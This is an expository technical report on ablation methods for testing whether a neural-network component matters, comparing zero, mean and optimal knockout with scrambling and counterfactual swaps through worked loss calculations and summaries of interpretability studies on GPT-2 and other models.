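# Knockout, scrambling and deletion as tests of whether a model component matters

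## Testing a component by removing it

In an ablation study, researchers disable one part of a system and observe how its performance changes. In a neural network, the part may be a single neuron or a whole layer, and researchers usually measure performance by the loss, a number that grows as the model's predictions get worse. A sharp rise in loss is evidence that the part mattered for those predictions. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines as the study of a network's inner computations with the aim of translating them into algorithms people can follow.

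The later layers of a network need a value for every input, so a researcher who removes a component has to choose what replaces its output. The measured damage depends on that choice.

### Activations, heads and directions

A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. The numbers it computes on the way are its activations. They change with every input, while the weights, which training has fixed, stay the same. Nearly all the language models in this literature are transformers, which keep one vector of numbers for each token position. At the start this vector encodes the token and its position, and each layer then reads it, computes something, and adds the result back in. Oh, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs*, write the update at each layer as

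x_new = x_old + a + m

where a is the output of the layer's attention part and m the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that works on each position separately. The running vector x is the residual stream. The Bau Lab, in its course notes on transformers, credits Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) with introducing the idea.

Attention carries information from one position to another through several attention heads working in parallel. Each head assigns weights to the positions available to it, uses those weights to combine transformed versions of the vectors there, and contributes one term to the sum a. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at the final position into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

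Each attention head adds its output to the residual stream as a separate term, so a researcher can replace one head's output, leave the other heads in its layer unchanged, and let the later layers recompute from the altered stream.

Some components that researchers remove, such as features, are not separate parts of the network's architecture. A feature, as Kowalska and Kwaśnicka use the word, is an interpretable property that the network encodes, and formally it is a direction in activation space. If u is the unit vector in that direction, the feature's value on an input with activation x is the dot product u·x. This assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) states as the view that concepts form linear subspaces in a model's representations. Single neurons are often worse units than directions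 because one neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, count neurons, directions, attention heads and entire layers as components, and the word has the same meaning here.

### The loss and the loss gap

Cross-entropy loss on a single prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the right answer. The loss is 0 when p is 1, ln 2 = 0.693 when p is 0.5, and 4.6 when p is 0.01. It is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. Each extra nat of loss corresponds to dividing p by about 2.7.

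For example, a small model might choose between answers A and B. One component holds a feature z, which is 2 on half of the inputs and 4 on the other half, and A is right exactly when z = 4. The rest of the model turns z into a logit of 2(z − 3) for A, while B has a fixed logit of 0. When z = 4, the logit for A is 2, so A gets a probability of 1/(1 + e^−2) = 0.881. When z = 2, the logit for A is −2, so B gets the same probability. The loss of the unmodified model, called the intact loss, is therefore ln(1 + e^−2) = 0.127 nats on every input. Interventions on the component change z but not the formula 2(z − 3), and the resulting losses vary widely.

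The loss gap is the loss after the intervention minus the intact model's loss. Researchers use various names for it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022), for example, measures how much a linguistic property matters by the absolute increase in cross-entropy after removing 96 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model.

Measuring the gap also requires a target to compare the model's output against. The two common targets are the true label and the intact model's own predictions. Li and Janson prefer the intact model's predictions because they aim to interpret the model, not the task. Their loss is then a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and positive otherwise. The intact model therefore has zero loss, and the gap equals the loss after intervention.

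The two targets can give gaps of opposite sign. Suppose that on some input with two possible answers the intact model gives the right one a probability of 0.6, and that removing a component raises this to 0.9. Against the label, the loss falls from 0.511 to 0.105 nats, a gap of −0.405, and the component looks harmful. Against the model's own predictions, the gap is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1) = +0.311 nats, because the output has changed considerably. The first gap measures whether the component helped the model to be right, and the second measures how much it shaped the model's output. The two gaps are equal on average only if each answer is right as often as the intact model's probabilities imply. The two-value example, which uses the label as its target, does not meet that condition, because A is always right when z = 4 and the model gives it only 88%.

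### Why reading a network is not enough

An easier way to look for information in a network is to train a probe, without changing the network. A probe is a simple classifier that takes activations as input and predicts some property, such as the tense of a sentence. High accuracy shows that the classifier can extract the property from the activations, but it doesn't show whether the model uses the property. In the two-value example, if we change the factor 2 in the logit formula to 0, the component still holds z and a probe still recovers it perfectly. But the logit is then 0 on every input, so changing z cannot affect the answer.

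Trained networks can also encode information that does not help with their task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense could not help. Probes still recovered tense from the trained encoders with 78% to 83% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, and did about as well on encoders whose training data mixed the tenses. Much of this information probably came from the pretrained word vectors the encoders started with. When encoders trained on the mixed data started with random vectors instead, probes recovered tense with only 60% to 63% accuracy.

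In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed information from BERT, a model trained to fill in masked words, and measured how well it still predicted words. A linear probe could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer. Removing the directions that the probe relied on barely changed BERT's word-prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Removing coarse part-of-speech information in the same way cut accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%. Across the six properties they studied, they found no correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much removing it reduced BERT's accuracy. The phrase result, however, comes from words that BERT could see. On masked words, which BERT was mostly trained to predict, the same kind of removal lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9%.

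The most controlled case comes from Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*. They trained two-layer transformers to continue strings of nested brackets, a task with a known correct procedure, which is to find the most recent bracket still open and close it. The depth of nesting was readable from the residual stream (a probe's estimates correlated with the true depth at 0.67), yet removing the depth directions did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking the single attention link from the closing bracket to its partner reduced accuracy by about 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for a randomly chosen link. But when Sharma and colleagues intervened inside the attention computation instead, they found that the depth and distance directions helped determine where the model attended. A null result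 therefore applies only to the intervention tested and the place in the model where it was made.

Larger models show a weaker form of the same gap between what a probe detects and what the model uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truthfulness in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of features from a large dictionary, to find which features the probe weighted most. They also ranked the features by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The two lists shared only about 12% of their entries. Removing 16 features that appeared on both lists flipped the model's true-or-false answer on 13% of statements, compared with 6% for 16 features found only on the probe's list and 1% for random ones. Over five repetitions with slightly larger sets, the averages were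 10.5%, 5.9% and 1.0%. The features that only the probe favoured therefore had about half the effect of the shared ones, and the probe alone could not distinguish the two groups.

Activations can also affect a model's answer even when probes recover little from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects and found that replacing certain middle-layer activations changed the model's answer, although probes recovered little about the count from them. The paper also cautions that an intervention alone doesn't show what information those activations carried.

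When a researcher changes one thing in a model, any difference in the output came from that change. But the change may be broader than intended. Attention heads removed to target one property also carry others, so *Probing via Prompting* treats the rise in loss only as an indicator of relative importance.

### The indirect-object task

Many of these methods have been tested on the indirect-object task. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Interpretability in the Wild* to study GPT-2-small, the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. A typical prompt, in Li and Janson's version, is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", and the correct continuation is "John". The answer is a single token and follows a short rule: it is the name that is not the subject of the last clause. Researchers can generate as many prompts as they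 like by putting new names, places and objects into fixed templates.

Wang and colleagues scored the model mainly by the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Over 100,000 prompts it averaged 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time. The right name's average probability was only 49%, however, because the model also gave probability to other words. Since the logit difference compares only the two names, an intervention that moves probability from both of them to "the" can raise the cross-entropy loss without changing the logit difference. A difference in scoring may explain why *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only about 80% for the same model on the task.

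Wang and colleagues intervened on one head after another and traced most of the behaviour to 26 heads. Some copy the right name to the output. Others, which they named Negative Name Mover Heads, make the right name less likely, and disrupting the direct effect of two such heads made the logit difference larger. This disruption is an improvement if the score is based on the right name, but damage if it is based on the intact model's predictions. Li and Janson later compared six ways of replacing a component's value on this task. GPT-2-small dates from 2019 and the prompts are artificial, so such comparisons are better evidence about the methods than about how current models handle names.

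### Three words

The field has no settled terminology. "Ablation" is the general term, and Kowalska and Kwaśnicka give "knockout" as a synonym. Wang and colleagues first describe a knockout as deleting a node, which amounts to setting its output to zero, but then replace the output with an average instead. Oh and colleagues count either method as a knockout. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) uses "knockout" for blocking the output of a whole module.

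"Attention knockout", as *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva et al., 2023) uses the term, means cutting the attention links between chosen positions. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) uses it to find the layers at which information about a fact's subject reaches the end of a prompt. The procedure removes nothing from the residual stream, and Geva and colleagues point out that information may already have crossed between the chosen positions in an earlier layer.

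In this report, knockout means setting a component to one fixed value for every input: zero (zero knockout), the component's average (mean knockout), or whichever constant gives the lowest loss (optimal knockout). Scrambling gives a component the value it takes on another, randomly drawn input; most papers call this resample ablation. Deletion projects a direction or subspace out of the representation, usually at every place that writes it. Li and Janson use "deletion" for the harm caused by a component no longer carrying information about the current input, which this report calls information loss. Cutting an attention link is a separate operation and keeps its own name.

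## Knockout: setting a component to a fixed value

In a knockout, a researcher replaces a component's output with the same constant on every input. Let v(x) be the value the component takes on input x when nobody intervenes, and let M(x, c) be the model's output on x when the researcher sets the component to c. The unmodified model is then M(x, v(x)). Averaging the loss of M(x, c) over the chosen inputs gives a function of the constant alone, G(c), and the loss gap is G(c) minus the intact loss. The common knockouts differ only in c:

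- zero knockout: c = 0
- mean knockout: c = the average of v(x) over the inputs
- optimal knockout: c = the value at which G(c) is lowest

Li and Janson introduced optimal knockout, which they call "optimal ablation".

All of these knockouts stop the component from responding to the input, but they differ in what they put in place of its output. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, used knockouts to shrink GPT-2-small to the parts that a single task needs. They point out that every attention head adds its output to the residual stream, so setting that output to zero is equivalent to removing the head. Setting it to its mean is equivalent to replacing the head with a fixed vector, a bias term.

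Zero knockout measures the effect of removing everything the component wrote, including any part that never changes. Mean knockout keeps the unchanging part and measures only the effect of removing the variation around it. Optimal knockout measures how well the rest of the model could perform if it received the most helpful constant.

The mean also depends on which inputs the researcher averages over. Suppose a head signals that the next word is a name. On indirect-object prompts the next word is always a name, so the head's output is nearly the same across these prompts, and its mean still carries the signal. Mean knockout would then show almost no gap. If the researcher averaged over ordinary text instead, the mean would lose most of the signal and the gap could be large.

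### Knockouts in the two-value example

In the two-value example, z is 2 or 4 equally often. A is the correct answer when z is 4, and the logit for A is 2(z − 3).

Mean knockout sets z to 3. The logit becomes 0, both answers get a probability of 0.5, and the loss is ln 2 = 0.693 nats on every input. A forecaster who knew only that A and B are equally common would have the same loss.

Zero knockout sets z to 0, which makes the logit −6. In the intact model the logit never falls below −2, so zero knockout gives B a higher probability, 0.998, than the intact model ever does. The loss is 0.002 nats when B is right and 6.002 when A is right, for an average of 3.002. Zero and mean knockout remove the same information, because each holds z constant across inputs. But zero knockout raises the loss by 2.88 nats from the intact value of 0.127, while mean knockout raises it by 0.57.

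To find the best constant, let p be the share of inputs on which z = 4. With z fixed, the model gives A the same probability q on every input, and the average loss is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q). This is lowest when q = p. Setting the logit 2(c − 3) equal to ln(p/(1 − p)) gives

c* = 3 + ½ ln(p/(1 − p))

while the mean of z is 2 + 2p. At p = 0.5 both formulas give 3, so mean knockout is optimal. At p = 0.9 the mean is 3.8 and the best constant is about 4.10.

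| z set to | Loss when z = 4 on 50% of inputs | Loss when z = 4 on 90% of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| its own value (intact model) | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| zero | 3.002 | 5.402 |
| its mean | 0.693 (z = 3) | 0.344 (z = 3.8) |
| the best constant | 0.693 (z = 3) | 0.325 (z ≈ 4.10) |

Li and Janson explain that no constant does better than the mean if the model's output is a linear function of the component's value and the loss is the squared distance from the intact output. Real networks are far from linear, so the mean can be arbitrarily bad. In the two-value example, the only nonlinear step turns a logit into a loss, and its effect is small. The loss is 0.019 nats higher with the mean than with the best constant.

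The best constant, 4.10, is higher than any value z takes. A forecaster who cannot see z should give A 90%, but the intact model gives A only 88% when z = 4 and would need a higher z to reach 90%. If we score against the intact model's predictions instead of the labels, the best constant drops to about 3.71, below the mean, because the model's average probability for A is 80%.

Another candidate is the component's most common value. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) proposed this and called it peak ablation. The method sorts a neuron's activations into bins and uses the midpoint of the fullest bin. With z = 4 on 90% of inputs, the peak is 4 and the loss is 0.327 nats, lower than with the mean. With an even split, z has two peaks, and fixing it at either one gives a loss of 1.127 nats, higher than with the mean.

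### Total ablation, information loss and spoofing

Li and Janson begin their case for the best constant by asking how well the model could have done on the task without the component. They measure performance as expected loss against the intact model's predictions. The researcher may change only the component's value. "Without the component" means that the replacement value carries no information about the current input.

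Li and Janson call an ablation total if it replaces the component's value with a value C that is statistically independent of the input X. C may be random, so scrambling with an independently drawn input qualifies, as does any constant. They call adding random noise to the component's own value a partial ablation, because the noisy value still depends on X.

The last part of the question, the word "could", refers to the best performance possible without the component. Suppose two total ablations remove the same component and one leaves a higher loss. Neither gives the model any information about the input through that component, so Li and Janson conclude that the extra loss cannot be due to the component's absence and that the lower loss is the better measure.

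Replacing a component's value can harm the model's performance in two ways. Information loss is the harm done when later layers no longer receive information about the input x that they used. Spoofing is the additional harm done by the new value itself. That value may cause the model to treat x as a different input, or it may conflict with what other components carry about x and produce later activations that never arose in training.

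Li and Janson illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs and relies entirely on one component to tell them apart. It assigns probability 1 to the first label on one input and to the second label on the other. Without the component's information, a sensible output would be 50% for each label, which gives a loss of ln 2 nats. If a researcher instead sets the component to its value from the other input, the classifier assigns the correct label zero probability and the loss is infinite.

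We can separate the two harms in the two-value example. With an even split, no constant gives a loss below 0.693 nats, so any total ablation must raise the loss by at least 0.57 nats. The remaining 2.31 nats of the zero gap come from spoofing.

People often describe this problem as pushing the model "out of distribution", into states that did not occur in training. Li and Janson consider this description too imprecise for internal components. One neuron's value is usually almost determined by the other neurons in its layer, so nearly any intervention produces a combination that never occurred in training. Some of those combinations are harmless because later layers respond to the new value as they did to the old one. Even an ordinary value can spoof, as in the classifier above.

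Dropout is a training method that randomly sets parts of the network to zero, so later layers learn to treat zero as the absence of information. Zero knockout on such a network should therefore measure information loss accurately. But retraining with dropout produces a different model from the one under study, and Li and Janson expect the new model to spread the same computation over many components, since any of them might be missing at a given training step. The gaps would then be more accurate but less useful for identifying what each component does.

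### Why no total ablation beats the best constant

The theorem states that optimal knockout has the lowest loss gap of all total ablations. Its proof is short:

1. Take any total ablation, with a replacement C that may be random.
2. Consider only the cases in which C happens to equal some value c. Because C is independent of the input, the inputs in those cases have the same distribution as all the inputs, and their average loss is G(c).
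3. The overall loss is therefore the average of G(C) over the possible values of C.
4. An average cannot be lower than the smallest value that goes into it, and the smallest value of G is G(c*), the loss under optimal knockout.

Step 2 fails if the replacement depends on the input, because each value can then be matched to the inputs it suits. In the extreme case, the intact model, the "replacement" is v(x) itself. Its loss in the two-value example is 0.127 nats, lower than any constant can achieve.

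If another total ablation gives a larger gap than optimal knockout, the entire difference is therefore spoofing. The optimal gap may still include some spoofing. Li and Janson note that a component may carry such strong and exact information that every possible value points to some particular input, leaving no neutral constant. The optimal gap is thus an upper limit on information loss, and the lowest one that any total ablation can provide.

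Li and Janson compare only total ablations, and an experiment on factual recall shows why. Causal tracing, an established technique, hides the subject of a factual prompt, such as the Eiffel Tower, by adding random noise to the vectors that encode it. Li and Janson replaced those vectors with a fitted constant instead. GPT-2-XL, the largest GPT-2 model, gave the right answer an average probability of 30.6% on intact prompts, 12.3% with noise and 8.7% with the constant. The constant did more damage than the noise even though they had fitted it to keep the damage low, probably because a noisy vector still resembles the original and so keeps some information about the subject.

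The constant also showed more clearly where the model retrieves the fact. Li and Janson restored the original outputs of five neighbouring attention layers at the last position and measured how much of the lost probability this recovered. With the constant, restoring layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6%, while windows centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered 1.7% on average. With noise, the best window recovered 20.2% and the middle layers 7.0%.

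### The gaps on the indirect-object task

To measure how much spoofing occurs in practice, Li and Janson removed GPT-2-small's 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers one at a time on the indirect-object task. They tried six replacements for each component's value: zero, the mean, a scrambled value, an optimal value, a counterfactual value, and the mean of counterfactual values. A counterfactual value is the component's value on the same prompt with the names changed to other random names.

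| Replacement | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median component) | Rank correlation with the counterfactual gap | Average gap (KL divergence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 | 0.0584 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 | 0.0405 |
| Scrambling | 17.7% | 0.828 | 0.0559 |
| Mean over changed prompts | 31.7% | 0.833 | 0.0412 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 | 0.0035 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 | 0.0296 |

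For the median component, spoofing accounts for at least 89% of the zero gap, 67% of the mean gap and 82% of the scrambling gap. Treating the zero gap as the value of the component's information would overstate that value about ninefold.

If every gap were too large by the same factor, researchers could still rank components correctly. The rank correlations measure how closely two methods agree on the order of the 156 components, with 1 meaning identical order. Li and Janson use counterfactual replacement as the reference because the changed prompt shares most of its words with the original, so the new value is rarely inconsistent with what other components carry. Zero knockout has the lowest correlation with that reference, 0.590, and optimal knockout has the highest, 0.907. If the reference is right, a ranking from zero knockout would often put the wrong components near the top.

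But counterfactual replacement is a doubtful reference. It is a partial ablation, because the changed prompt keeps most of x, and the theorem does not establish whether its gap should be above or below the optimal one. The two methods can agree closely on rank and still disagree widely about how much the top few components matter, and the average gaps suggest that they do. For the median component the optimal gap is 89% of the counterfactual gap, but the average optimal gap is only 12% of the average counterfactual gap, so a minority of components must have large counterfactual gaps and much smaller optimal ones. Spoofing could account for this, because after counterfactual replacement a head that copies a name would supply one that does not appear in the prompt.

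### Circuits

Li and Janson also applied the method to circuits. A circuit is a small part of the network that can perform a task alone, and researchers test one by replacing everything outside it. Li and Janson defined circuits as sets of connections, each of which carries one component's output into another. They counted 32,491 connections in GPT-2-small and searched for the set that kept the model's predictions closest to the original.

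With 1,000 connections kept on the indirect-object task, setting the rest to optimal constants gave a loss 32% lower than using counterfactual values, 62% lower than using means and 88% lower than using scrambled values. Measured by optimal knockout, a few connections explain much more of the behaviour than they appeared to under other methods.

Li and Janson then compared the circuits found by search with ones that earlier researchers had traced by hand. Under mean, scrambled or counterfactual replacement, the search found circuits with fewer connections than the hand-traced one and a loss 84–85% lower. Under optimal knockout, the best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower. On a second task, in which the model completes a sentence such as "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year, the improvement was 70–84% under the other methods and 42% under optimal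 knockout. Li and Janson argue that people who had studied the model closely probably did find the important parts, so the method under which their circuits score well is more trustworthy.

That argument depends on its assumption about the hand-traced circuits. The lower losses are weak evidence by themselves, since the theorem guarantees that for any given circuit the best constants do at least as well as means or scrambled values. The search also had more to adjust, because it fitted the constants while choosing the connections. The comparison with counterfactual values is more informative because the theorem does not guarantee its result.

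### Is the lowest loss the right measure?

The theorem is sound, but it applies only to the question Li and Janson chose. They concede that they have no exact definition of importance and that there may be no mathematical way to show that one measure of it is correct. They defend their method partly on the grounds that it works well in the applications they tried.

Which constant to use depends on the question. Suppose z is 4 on every input and A is always right. The component then carries no information about the input. Mean knockout leaves it at 4, so the gap is zero. Optimal knockout also gives a gap of zero when measured against the intact model's predictions. But setting the component to zero raises the loss from 0.127 to 6.002 nats. That increase matters to an engineer who wants to know whether she can delete the component without replacing it, so dismissing it as spoofing would be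 a mistake. The same increase is misleading for someone who wants to know what the component conveys about each input.

García-Carrasco and colleagues showed how much the choice of constant can matter in pruning. They went through GPT-2-small from the last layer to the first and removed each component whose knockout raised the KL divergence by less than a threshold. On a task where the model completes three-letter acronyms, zero knockout let them remove at most about 20% of the parameters (not counting the embedding tables) before accuracy collapsed. Mean knockout let them remove 33% while keeping 100% accuracy on their validation set. This left all the MLP layers but only 2 of the 144 attention heads. The model didn't need the other 142 heads to respond to the prompt, but it may still have needed their average outputs, which stayed in the network as bias terms and contain whatever acronym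 prompts have in common.

A fitted constant can also contain information about the task. In the 90% case above, the value 4.10 encodes the fact that A is right nine times out of ten. It carries no information about any particular input, so it satisfies the definition of total ablation, but it is not neutral. If we score against labels, such a constant can even beat the intact model. With z = 4 on every input, raising c without limit drives the loss towards zero and makes the gap negative. Scoring against the intact model's own predictions, as Li and Janson do, rules this out.

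A more serious worry, which Li and Janson acknowledge, is that the best constant used in optimal knockout may elicit mechanisms the model did not use for the task, especially where several computations could lead to the same answer. The measured loss then reflects a model that works in a new way, and the removed component looks less important than it was. Li and Janson think this is unlikely on complex tasks because spare mechanisms would waste a network's capacity, but they do not test this argument.

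The constant c* is also an estimate, because there is no formula for it in a real network. Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that also trains the network. Gradient descent can stop at a value that is good but not the best, which makes the reported gap too large. It can also fit peculiarities of the examples used to choose the constant, which makes the gap look too small unless the researcher measures it on new examples.

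Several further decisions affect the result:

- Position: in the single-component tests they fitted a separate constant for each token position, up to the length of the shortest prompt, with one shared constant after that. In the circuit tests they used one constant for all positions.
- The opening token: every prompt begins with the same padding token, which cannot distinguish one input from another, so they left the component's value there unchanged.
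- The space of allowed values: an attention head can write only to a small part of the residual stream, so they restricted its constant to that part. Otherwise the fitted value could have contributed in directions that the head never reaches.

Mean knockout also needs care. If the mean is taken separately at each position, then at the last position of the longest prompt in a set it comes from a single prompt and so identifies that prompt. Li and Janson avoided this by pooling the later positions.

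A small optimal gap still means that some constant does about as well as the component's real output on these inputs. Li and Janson suggest extending the idea to several constants. If a component with thousands of possible values can be replaced, with little loss, by whichever of k constants works best for each input, it is acting as a classifier with k classes. In the two-value example, using one constant raises the loss by 0.57 nats, while using the two constants 2 and 4 reproduces the component's output exactly.

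### When zero and the mean agree

Optimal knockout requires a fitting run for every component, so many researchers still set the component to zero or its mean. Which one they choose can reverse a finding, as an independent researcher reported in May 2026 for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. The researcher was studying induction, in which a model continues a repeated pattern, for example by predicting B after "A B … A". They trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at layer 12, picked the feature that responded most to such patterns, and removed the layer's attention heads one at a time to find which ones activated it.

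Zeroing head 3 cut the feature's value by 57%, while zeroing the head whose removal most hurt the model's accuracy on the task cut it by only 12%. Head 3 therefore looked like the feature's source. But when the researcher instead set head 3 to its mean over the same sequences, the feature's value rose by 7%. No head changed the value by more than about 14% under mean knockout, so the apparent link between head 3 and the feature disappeared.

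Both knockouts make the head's output the same on every input, so they remove the same information. The difference between −57% and +7% must therefore come from the shift between the head's average output and zero. Zero may have been an abnormal value that disturbed the rest of the computation, which is how the researcher explained it. Or the head's average output may raise the feature by a constant amount, which zeroing removes. In either case, the head's response to the particular sequence was not what kept the feature high.

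The researcher acknowledged the limits of the case, which covers one model, one layer and one size of autoencoder. The qualitative result held across three training runs of the autoencoder, but the effect sizes come from one run. The sequences were artificial, and the researcher did not run a scrambling test. The researcher also measured the value of a feature, not the model's loss. The mean-knockout result fits either many heads each contributing a little or several heads each being sufficient alone. The two knockout methods do not always conflict. When the researcher removed a different head, a second feature in the same layer fell by about 30% under both.

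In a larger study, *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) damaged five language models of about a billion parameters each and compared the models' faulty text with the speech of people who have aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. They zeroed weights instead of activations, and often only a random share of the weights in one matrix. A component with some of its weights missing still responds to the input, so most of these lesions are not knockouts in the sense used here. The choice of zero raises the same question, though, and when they replaced the same weights in Gemma-3-1B-Instruct with averages, the results agreed closely with those from zeroing.

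Replacing weights with the average over their whole matrix gave nearly the same KL divergence from the intact model as setting them to zero, with a median difference of about 2%. A matrix's positive and negative weights almost cancel, so its average is close to zero, and the replacement values had only 0.002 times the size (norm) of the weights they replaced. Averages over single rows and columns were larger, at 0.025 and 0.049 times the size of the removed weights respectively, and the median differences in KL divergence grew to about 17% and 55%.

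Even the whole-matrix average did not produce exactly the same text as zeroing. Roll and colleagues compared the outputs on simple standardized features and found an average distance of 1.37 between a mean lesion and the matching zero lesion. That is larger than the distance of 1.16 between zero lesions to one attention matrix and zero lesions to the MLP matrices. Mean and zero lesions are therefore much more alike in the amount of damage they cause than in its form.

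Pochinkov and colleagues found the same pattern in activations. In four models, most individual coordinates of attention-head outputs varied roughly symmetrically around zero, but a minority were centred elsewhere or had two peaks. The researchers then fixed randomly chosen coordinates, 10% more at a time. Fixing half of them raised the loss of the language model Mistral 7B from 1.89 nats to 2.35 with peak (most common) values, 2.43 with means and 2.49 with zeros. In an image model, the losses were 2.52, 2.47 and 2.46, a difference well within the variation between repeated runs.

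Their results also show that a sensible constant can be far from the best one. In RoBERTa, a model that fills in masked words, they fixed 90% of the coordinates and got losses of 12.99 with zeros, 13.31 with means and 13.53 with peak values. Replacing the same coordinates with the values they took on random tokens gave a loss of 11.32. By Li and Janson's theorem, some set of constants must do at least as well as those random values, but all three standard choices did worse. At that level of damage, the model barely worked under any method, with an accuracy of about 11% at best compared with 73% intact.

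Zero and mean knockout should therefore agree when a component's average output is close enough to zero that the difference has little effect on later layers. Pochinkov and colleagues looked at single coordinates, but a whole head or layer combines many of them, and a few with large averages may be enough to make the two methods give different results. A researcher can measure the average before running any knockout. If it is far from zero, the gap measured with zero knockout cannot substitute for the gap measured with mean knockout.

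## Scrambling: giving a component its value from another input

Scrambling replaces a component's value on one input with its value on another. For each input x, the researcher draws a second input x′, called the donor, at random from the same dataset, runs the model on it, and copies the component's value v(x′) into the run on x. In the notation used for knockouts, the model's output is M(x, v(x′)), and the scrambling loss is the average loss over random pairs of x and x′.

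Researchers can also record the component's value on every input in the dataset and shuffle the values among the inputs. This keeps each value's frequency exactly the same. The expected loss is the same as with independent draws if inputs can get their own values back. Forbidding this makes a wrong value slightly more likely in a small dataset. In the two-value example with ten inputs, five for each value of z, an input would receive the wrong value with probability 5/9 instead of 1/2.

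In that example z is 2 or 4 equally often, and the logit for A is 2(z − 3). After scrambling, half of the inputs receive a value equal to their own, and their loss stays at 0.127 nats. The other half receive the opposite value, so the model gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.881 and the loss rises to 2.127 nats. The average loss is 1.127 nats, compared with 0.693 for mean knockout. Both interventions remove all the information z carried about the input, but mean knockout makes the model give each answer a probability of 0.5, while scrambling makes it confidently wrong on half of the inputs.

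### Random donors and matched donors

A counterfactual swap, such as the one that changes the names in the indirect-object task, also copies a value from another input, but the researcher chooses an input that resembles the current input x. The new value may therefore still contain some information about x.

Suppose we change the two-value example so that the matching rule picks a donor with the same z as the current input 75% of the time. The model then errs on a quarter of the inputs, and the average loss is 0.127 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.627 nats. This is below 0.693, the lowest loss any constant can achieve, so the swap must be leaking information. If the researcher instead always picks a donor with the opposite z, the loss is 2.127 nats on every input. The result of a counterfactual swap therefore depends heavily on what the matching rule holds fixed and what it changes.

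Matching also takes more work than scrambling, which needs only a dataset. Li and Janson point out that someone has to devise a new matching rule for each task, and that on text the method relies on pairs of prompts with the same word in nearly every position. Such pairs may not exist for broad behaviours.

### Permutation importance

Statisticians applied the same procedure to the input variables of a model before anyone applied it to the inside of a network. Merrick, in *Randomized Ablation Feature Importance*, traces the idea to at least 2001, when Leo Breiman added noise to variables to find out how random forests (models that combine many decision trees) used them. The technique is often called permutation importance. Merrick replaces one variable with an independent draw from its own distribution, so the new value is as typical as the old one but useless for predicting the target. He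 defines the variable's importance as the resulting rise in expected loss.

Because the draws are random, the measured rise in loss has a sampling error, and Merrick gives a confidence interval for it. In the two-value example, scrambling raises the loss on each input by either 0 or 2 nats. With 100 inputs, the 95% interval around the true average rise of 1 nat is about ±0.2 nats. Mean knockout gives the same loss on every input in this example, so it has no sampling error.

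The usual objection to permutation importance is that shuffling one variable on its own creates impossible combinations. If a researcher shuffles the ages in a table of patients, some rows will describe a four-year-old with three children. The model never learned from rows like these, so its errors on them are poor evidence of how it uses age for real patients. The problem is worse inside a network, where one component's value often nearly determines another's. Conflicts between these values are a form of spoofing.

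### Why scrambling usually does more damage than the mean

One reason is that scrambling changes the component's value more than mean knockout does. Let the value v(x) have mean μ and variance σ². Mean knockout changes it by μ − v(x), and the average square of this change is σ². Scrambling changes it by v(x′) − v(x). These two values are independent and have the same mean, so the average square of their difference is the sum of their variances, 2σ². The root-mean-square change is σ for mean knockout and √2 σ for scrambling. In the two-value example, mean knockout always moves z by 1, while scrambling moves it by 0 or 2 equally often, for a root-mean-square change of √2 ≈ 1.41. The same result holds for a component with many coordinates if σ² is the sum of the coordinates' variances.

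If donors are matched and the donor's value has correlation ρ with the current one, the average squared change becomes 2σ²(1 − ρ). This is smaller than the change from mean knockout when ρ is above 0.5. The 75% rule above gives ρ = 0.5, so the matched swap and mean knockout make changes of equal size. The swap still gives a lower loss, 0.627 nats against 0.693, because the donor's value carries some information about the current one.

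If the loss gap grew with the square of the change, scrambling would produce exactly twice the gap of mean knockout. In Li and Janson's averages on the indirect-object task, scrambling's gap was only 1.38 times as large. The size of the change therefore explains why scrambling produced the larger gap there, but not how much larger it was.

If the loss on each input is convex in the component's value, mean knockout never gives a higher average loss than scrambling, even when the changes to that value are large. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function's values is at least its value at the average. The average loss over all donor values is therefore at least the loss at their mean, which is the value mean knockout uses.

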